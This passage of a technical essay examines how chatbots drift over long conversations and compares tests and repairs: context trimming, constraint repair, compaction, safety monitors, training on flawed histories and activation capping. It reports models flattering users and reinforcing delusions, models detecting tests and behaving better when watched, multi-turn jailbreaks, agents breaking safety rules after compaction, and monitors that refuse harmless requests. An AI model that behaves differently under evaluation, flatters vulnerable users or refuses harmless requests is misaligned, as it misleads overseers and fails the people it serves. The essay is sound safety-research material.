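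The pairs in which the model ended up behaving differently diverged latest, at message 4.2 on average, compared with 2.6 for pairs that differed only on the surface. If an unlucky early reply usually decided the outcome, one would expect them to have diverged earliest. Pulipaka and colleagues think that small differences accumulate until they change the outcome of a borderline case. The evidence for this is weak, because the model that compared the pairs may have marked the divergence at the first important difference in behaviour and ignored smaller ones before it.

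Some of the changed verdicts may also be grading noise. The grader's verdicts differed in 25% of the sycophancy pairs where the comparing model found no relevant difference in behaviour, compared with 37% of those where it found one. Grading every transcript several times would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grader. To separate the model's contribution from the simulated user's, a tester could rerun the scenarios with scripted user messages and see how much of the remaining disagreement disappears.

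### Multi-turn tests of current models

Developers now test their leading models over several turns as well as on single messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and for mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again includes multi-turn jailbreaks and simulated users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories".

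In Anthropic's tests, single-message and multi-turn results have not changed together from model to model. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Claude Opus 5, released earlier in the year, rarely failed on harmful single messages. Over several turns it was in line with Opus 4.8, although its replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than they should have been. On Anthropic's new multi-turn test of election integrity, Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

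The meaning of "about as well" depends on how many conversations the testers ran and how often they reran them. If two models each went through 100 scenarios once, and reruns were as unstable as in FIGS, the difference between their failure rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about ten points could be chance. Conversation length matters as much, because two models that are equally safe for five turns could be very different after 50.

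The largest outside test so far comes from Transluce, a research organisation. In August 2026 it published more than 50,000 simulated conversations, with over a million messages, between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, or ten turns. There were about 650 conversations per model version, and about four for each combination of user and model version.

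Transluce found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. By the rule of three, a model that never did so in 650 conversations could still do so as often as once in 220. Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Odd replies are unlikely to be the main cause of the higher rates, because too few ten-turn conversations would contain one. The transcripts are public, so other researchers can check when the failures began.

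### What simulated conversations leave out

Failure rates can depend heavily on which model plays the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced their simulated user with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, the three models' sycophancy rates barely changed. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of cold replies rose from 17% to 42%, because the stronger model kept returning to painful feelings that the assistant had ignored. Simulated users also lose track of their task. Nakash and colleagues had a model check whether user messages in the airline conversations fit the purpose of the task, and it judged that 28% of the ordinary simulated messages and 25% of the branched messages did not.

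The test conversations are also short, with five turns in FIGS and about ten in Transluce's tests, while the conversations that have ended worst ran to hundreds of turns. A tester can extrapolate from the rates of odd replies, failures and recoveries in short conversations, but only by assuming that those rates stay the same as conversations get longer.

Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next, as with the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT. If an odd reply in March leads a chatbot to save a note that the user has made an important discovery in physics, that note could affect its first reply in a new chat in June. To cover such cases, a test has to let the product write its own memories during one rollout and then start another rollout with them.

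Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a section on "metagaming", which means a model's reasoning about how it is being evaluated. A long simulated conversation gives the model more clues than a single message does. If the model behaves better after detecting the test, its late replies will look safer than they would in real use, which would hide the decline that the test is meant to find.

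Digital Today reported in June that OpenAI had developed Deployment Simulation, a method that uses older models to recreate real conditions of use before a new model's release and makes the new model less likely to notice the test. If an older model wrote the earlier replies in a recreated conversation, the new model receives them as a fixed history. Even if that history is very realistic, it may never contain the new model's own odd replies.

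### A test protocol

1. Write down what counts as a failure and what counts as an odd reply before running anything. Use the product's real system prompt, sampling settings and memory.
2. Draw several thousand replies to each of a few ordinary messages. Have a grader flag the odd ones and a person read them.
3. Run at least 40 complete conversations for each kind of user, as long as real ones if possible. Keep going after the first odd reply and after the first failure, so that recoveries show up.
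4. Run the earlier comparison of a rare bad reply, a common bad reply and a typical good one, all from the model itself, with the same next user message and about 20 continuations of each. Comparing the bad replies with the good one measures whether the model's own replies matter, and comparing the two bad ones measures whether rarity does.
5. Repeat step 4 with a simulated user who responds freely, to include the effect that goes through the user.
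6. Repeat steps 2, 4 and 5 from histories that the model created in step 3, for example at turns 10 and 30.
7. Grade a sample of transcripts twice, without telling the grader which branch they came from.
8. Publish the failure rate at each turn, along with the number of scenarios, the number of reruns and the length of the conversations.

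## Choosing a repair and checking its cost

Once a test has found a failure, a developer can act in several places. Software can change what the model reads, a monitor can stop a bad reply before the user sees it, training can change the weights, and whoever runs the model can alter its activations during the conversation. The two-state model gives a rough idea of what each kind of change is worth. With the same invented numbers as before, and one change at a time, it gives these failure rates:

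| Change | Conversations that fail within 50 turns |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1% |
| Risk per drifted turn falls from 10% to 5% | 6.5% |
| Odd replies become half as common | 4.4% |
| Software clears the context after every ten turns | 3.9% |
| Each drifted turn brings a 20% chance of recovery | 3.7% |

Halving the risk per drifted turn helps least, because a conversation that never recovers has many more turns in which to fail. The figure for clearing the context holds only if the drift disappears with the old text. A user who believes they have made a historic discovery will probably say so in the first message of the next chat, and then clearing would help less.

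### Giving the model less of its own text

The simplest repair is to stop sending the model everything it has written. Huang and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, using GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models:

- *Summaries*: keep every user message, but cut each earlier reply to one sentence.
- *Last exchange*: keep only the previous user message and the reply to it.
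- *User messages only*: put a placeholder where each earlier reply was.
- *Nothing*: send only the current message.

GPT-5 then compared each answer with the same model's answer given the full history. The summaries and the last exchange each did about as well on quality as the full history for three of the four models, with roughly an eighth of the text. User messages alone did about as well for only one model, and sending no history was clearly worse for all four. "About as well" here allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals, which is a generous standard.

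So much text can be left out because many user messages don't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Another 30.5% asked for a specific change, such as Python instead of Java, which a model can often make by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% were follow-ups like "And does George like it too?", which a model usually can't answer without knowing what came before.

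Removing old replies can also improve answers by eliminating what Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In its most common form, the model continues with the plan of an earlier reply even though the user has asked for something else. One user wanted a small test function for splitting Hebrew text. With the full history, the model reused a large piece of code from its first reply and never wrote the function, but it did write the function when given one-sentence summaries instead.

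A summary may help less when the problem is a false claim. "The assistant said the theory was a historic discovery" is a good summary of the odd reply in the invented physicist's conversation, but it keeps the harmful part. The study doesn't settle this, because it selected conversations about subjects such as coding, business and creative writing, excluded those that a classifier flagged as toxic, and scored quality and relevance but not safety.

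Huang and colleagues also trained a filter that decides at each turn whether to include the old replies. It estimates the probability $\hat P$ that the judge would prefer the answer written with the full history, and subtracts a charge for length. The software includes the replies if

$$\hat P-\lambda\hat\Delta\ge\tau,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the length of the old replies relative to the average, $\lambda$ sets the price of length and $\tau$ is the threshold. With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens. But its predictions are weak, with an F1 score of 0.61 (1 would be perfect). Since dropping old replies often does no harm anyway, the fair comparison is with a program that drops them at random and saves the same number of tokens.

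Software can also add text. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models part of a long coding session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. In a fresh chat, models tend to answer that they have no preferences. After the coding session, 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like style than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The drift appeared early in the session, and summarising the history didn't reliably remove it.

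One short inserted exchange, which reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the kind of answer wanted, did remove it for nearly all the models tested. Placebo exchanges suggest that much of the effect came from the interruption itself. The repair is very easy to apply, but a chatbot that names a favourite language does little harm, and the same exchange may not stop one from encouraging a delusion. Models that had to continue the same coding task called tools more accurately with the session than without it, so the session also contained useful information.

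### Repairing one turn

Starting a new chat removes a bad reply along with everything useful the user has explained. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to find the turn where the assistant misread the user and repair only that turn. Their method, Loci, treats a conversation as a list of constraints on what the user wants. If the user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", the assistant rules out the right flight and every later proposal is wrong.

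When the user rejects a proposal, Loci goes through the remaining candidates and works out which recorded constraints would have to be false if that candidate were the right one. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the user wants candidate $x$, given everything recorded and the rejection. Let $\tilde\ell_i(x)$ be 1 if $x$ satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that constraint $i$ is false is then

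$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\tilde\ell_i(x)].$$

Suppose the assistant in a guessing game has recorded that the animal is a bird, can fly and lives in the cold. It guesses a snowy owl, which is wrong. Three equally likely candidates remain: an emperor penguin, an Adélie penguin and a parrot. Both penguins contradict only "can fly", and the parrot contradicts only "lives in the cold". So "can fly" is false with probability 2/3, "lives in the cold" with probability 1/3, and "is a bird" with probability 0. If the highest of these probabilities is low, Loci keeps all the constraints. If it is moderate, Loci asks the user to confirm the most doubtful constraint, and if it is high, Loci deletes that constraint without asking.

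In free-form guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B, Loci took 8 more interactions on average to recover after the first wrong guess, compared with about 20 for the best simple rule for choosing which constraint to check and about 42 for starting again. Starting again takes so many interactions partly because the same model can misread the same answers a second time. Llama was also bad at finding its own mistakes. Recovery took much longer when it chose which constraints to check than when Loci did, so asking a chatbot where it went wrong is an unreliable way to find the faulty turn.

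Loci's advantage over starting again was much smaller in simulated requests for hotels and similar services, with planted errors. Loci needed 2.6 further interactions, compared with 3.2 for starting again. The difference was small because the assistant could recover any lost detail with one direct question. A fresh chat is a sensible repair when the user can easily repeat what matters.

Loci requires a finite list of things the user might want, a fixed goal, and a rejection from the user that reveals the failure. The physicist's conversation has no such list, and a flattered user has no reason to reject the flattery.

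### Keeping the warnings and rules

Any repair that removes text can remove something the next answer needs. Coding agents often face this problem because they work for hours and fill their context. Most popular agents then use compaction, in which a language model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). After compaction, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows users a warning that long threads and repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

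*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction keeps information an agent can reread from disk but drops some of the rules it can't reread. No alternative, including saving the whole earlier context to a file, consistently beat letting the agent write its own summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) examines cases where the lost rule is a safety constraint and the agent then does something unsafe.

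As a precaution, a developer can store such rules outside the summarised text and reinsert them after every compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether a user's constraint survives the summary and whether the model still follows it. A developer should also check these two things separately.

In a chat, trimming may remove a warning sign. Suppose a user writes at turn 3 that they haven't slept for four days, and at turn 30 asks for help with a resignation letter. If only the last exchange is kept, the request looks ordinary. Huang and colleagues' summaries would preserve the earlier message, because they shorten the assistant's replies and leave the user's messages whole. Of the four trimming methods they tested, summaries are therefore the safest for sensitive conversations, and they were also one of the two that did best on quality.

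Software can send the model a trimmed history and send the full transcript to a separate monitor. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence against users who build up to a harmful request over several turns. It explains that a monitor needs the whole conversation because one partly harmful reply is rarely a violation in itself but can indicate that the conversation is moving towards harm. The model still lacks the information that was trimmed, which OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to supply.

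Monitors also block harmless requests. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tests TrajSafe, a monitor that follows the course of a conversation. TrajSafe reduced the harm score from about 86% to just under 10% and intervened on only 5% of turns, whereas a prompting-based monitor intervened on 96%. With TrajSafe, Llama-3.1-8B refused 11.6% of harmless requests, 2.7 percentage points more than without it. Of the competing methods, the one that reduced harm most made the model refuse 55%.

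Intervening on even 5% of turns may be too often. If TrajSafe intervened at that rate in ordinary chats, 92% of 50-turn conversations would have at least one intervention. Developers should measure the intervention rate on long, harmless conversations before using such a monitor.

### Training on flawed histories

Training can make a model less sensitive to its old replies while leaving them in the conversation. As in DAgger, the training examples must include conversations that have already gone wrong, ideally through the model's own mistakes, since those are the mistakes that will occur in use. Random errors or another model's errors may require a different response.

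Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, with a wrong answer from the user or the assistant planted in the context. In tests with wrong answers in the context, accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning when the assistant had made the mistake, and 60% higher when the user had.

Both figures are relative gains, averaged over models and tests that differ greatly. With three earlier assistant mistakes in the context, Gemma-2-2B averaged 46% on the logical reasoning tests after the new training, compared with 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B averaged about 58% with either method. The 60% figure is also partly due to poor results from ordinary reinforcement learning. On one test with user mistakes, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from the untrained model's 72% to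 14%, while the new training raised it to 92%. That is more than six times the accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning, but 20 points above the untrained model.

A model could also learn a shortcut from such training. If the planted answer is always wrong, the model can improve its score by never choosing an answer already in the conversation. A test that sometimes plants the *correct* answer would reveal this. Nam and colleagues found that the gains didn't reliably carry over to live attempts, where a model answers the same question several times with its own earlier answers in view. They point out that a model in this position may also be unable to solve the problem.

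Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained on histories that the model had written itself. Their method, CCOPD, uses two copies of the same model:

1. The first copy, the student, receives a mathematics problem piece by piece and replies after each piece, often with a premature guess.
2. Once it has the whole problem, the student writes a final answer with all of its earlier replies still in the context.
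3. The second copy, the teacher, has the complete problem in one clean message. It writes nothing. It only computes how probable each possible next token would be at every point in the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights don't change.

This is on-policy distillation: "distillation" because one model learns from another's probabilities, and "on-policy" because it learns on text that it generated itself. Write $h$ for the messy history, $c$ for the clean message and $\hat y$ for the student's answer of $n$ tokens. Training reduces

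$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,\hat y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_0$ the teacher. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two copies agree. It becomes large if the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher finds very unlikely, such as a number left over from a premature guess.

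After training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems given in pieces rose from 66.0% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.3%. The training used only mathematics, but the average score on piecemeal instructions across five other kinds of task also rose, from 36.8 to 49.7. When Lin and colleagues inserted a wrong solution after a complete problem, the original model's accuracy fell to 33.0%, while the trained model still got 89.3% right.

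Training on flawed histories alone didn't produce the gain in mathematics. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to imitate target answers after the same histories, its accuracy on piecemeal problems stayed at 66.0%. A larger teacher with 14 billion weights raised it to only 69.9%. The method seems to work best when the model learns to respond as it would have with a clean history. It can't correct mistakes that the model also makes with a clean history.

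CCOPD trains only the final answer. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the intermediate replies, so that the model puts fewer bad guesses into the conversation. For those replies, the reference copy sees the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's earlier replies. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on piecemeal tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its accuracy with complete instructions fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. Without the training on intermediate replies, the piecemeal score was 4.5 points lower.

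Zheng and colleagues also tested the cheapest alternative. They replayed the original model's conversations with the same user messages and deleted all of its earlier replies before the final answer. The two gains, in percentage points, were similar:

| Task | Gain from deleting old replies | Gain from MAIGO training |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| Mathematics | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Database queries | 5.0 | 7.8 |
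| Programming | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The scoring differed slightly between the two columns. Deletion requires no training, but MAIGO can still be useful when the model needs its old replies. Deletion is unusually safe in these tasks because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. Real users also make requests like "shorten the second paragraph", which the model can't follow without the old reply. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* found that blanking out old replies lowered programming scores, so a developer should test deletion on the product's own tasks before relying on it.

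The deletion results are strong evidence that this model's own replies made its answers worse, although deletion also shortened the context. They provide little evidence about rare replies, and training on a model's own histories may not help much with those. If 6,000 training conversations each contain five earlier replies, and one reply in 500 is odd, the training data will contain only about 60 odd ones. A developer could collect more odd replies by sampling many replies to one message and keeping the odd ones, then train the model on what should follow them.

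MAIGO's weighting might even work against this. It gives less weight to intermediate replies whose probabilities differ most from those computed with the clean history. This raised the average score by 3.4 points, presumably because such examples are often unreliable. But the reply in which a model enthusiastically follows up its own odd announcement would also show a large difference, so it would count for less.

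Neither method's tests covered harmful advice or flattery. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model that better retains the user's request may also retain a harmful goal. In the physicist's case, the user's messages would still be full of excitement even if the model ignored its own earlier replies. Reasoning before answering also has a mixed record. It removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task but not the harm from wrong drafts on difficult problems.

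### Capping activations

Activation capping changes neither the text nor the weights. Lu and colleagues use the Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that separates the default assistant from other characters. While the model writes, software checks how far along this direction each activation vector lies and raises any value that is too low. If $z$ is the activation vector at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed, the rule is

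$$z\leftarrow z-v\,\min(z\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

Suppose $\tau=5$. If $z\cdot v=7$, the minimum is 0 and the software changes nothing. If $z\cdot v=3$, the minimum is $-2$, so the software adds $2v$, which raises the value to 5. The part of the vector perpendicular to the axis stays the same, which is why the model can stay on topic.

Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings covered 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later part of the network. To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues measured answers collected from the default assistant and the role-playing characters, then compared several percentiles of those measurements. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and they report that it is close to the default assistant's average. If so, many ordinary replies must fall below it, and the cap will alter those too.

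Lu and colleagues tested capping for side effects on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and found no loss of performance. On 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut they would still succeed roughly 26% to 35% of the time. These results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same prompts and benchmarks to choose the settings.

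Those prompts test assigned roles, while the evidence about gradual drift consists of a few case studies. In one, the user had worried relatives, and Qwen called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With capping, Qwen hedged instead and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. But the case studies replayed fixed user messages, so the user kept escalating regardless of what the model wrote. A real user might have calmed down, argued or left for another chatbot, so the replays can't show how the conversation would have ended.

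Like the drift measurements, capping needs access to the activations, and Lu and colleagues didn't test it on frontier or reasoning models. It may also need a new threshold for every language, because *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English don't transfer. If a language's ordinary replies lie below the English threshold, the cap would constantly push them up.

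Capping works whether the user or the model's own replies caused the drift, so it is useful when the cause is unknown. But it sets only a lower limit, so it can't stop a model from becoming *too much* like an assistant, as GPT-5.2 did when it kept offering frameworks. It is also unlikely to help the person with OCD whose chatbot keeps reassuring them, since reassurance is well within the normal range.

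### From symptom to repair

Before choosing a repair, a developer can send the user's latest message in a fresh chat, with any facts it depends on. If the model gives the same bad answer there, the history isn't needed to produce it, so trimming the history is unlikely to help. If the answer is good, the developer can separately add the user's earlier messages, the old replies, or neutral filler of the same length, and draw about 20 answers for each version.

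Every repair then needs two tests, one on the failure it should fix and one on conversations that were going well.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair to try | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old bug or wrong answer keeps coming back | The model copies its earlier reply | Summarise or remove that reply; train on the model's own histories | Same user message with and without the reply; follow-ups that need the reply |
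| The answer ignores details that arrived late | An early guess based on incomplete instructions | Restate everything in a fresh chat; CCOPD or MAIGO | Compare with complete instructions in one message |
| The user rejects one proposal after another | The assistant misread a requirement | Confirm the most doubtful requirement | Count the further turns needed, and compare with starting again |
| Answers get worse even after neutral filler | Length | Shorten the context | Compare short and long filler |
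| The character changes in emotional or philosophical talk | The user's messages, the model's replies or both | A short inserted exchange; activation capping | Live simulated users; ordinary tasks in every language the product supports |
| Flattery grows as the user pushes | Often the user's pressure and the model's usual behaviour | Train the model to push back | Fresh chats with the same claims; cases where the user is right |
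| A very rare reply sends the conversation off course | Sampling | Catch the reply with a monitor; train on what should follow it | Many continuations from real odd replies; false alarms in ordinary chats |
| An agent breaks a rule after compaction | The summary left the rule out | Store the rule separately and insert it again | Look for the rule in the new context, then test whether the agent follows it |
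| The chatbot misses a warning sign from much earlier | Trimming removed it, or the model overlooked it | Keep the user's messages; give a monitor the full transcript | Put a sign at turn 3 and an ambiguous request at turn 30; count needless refusals |
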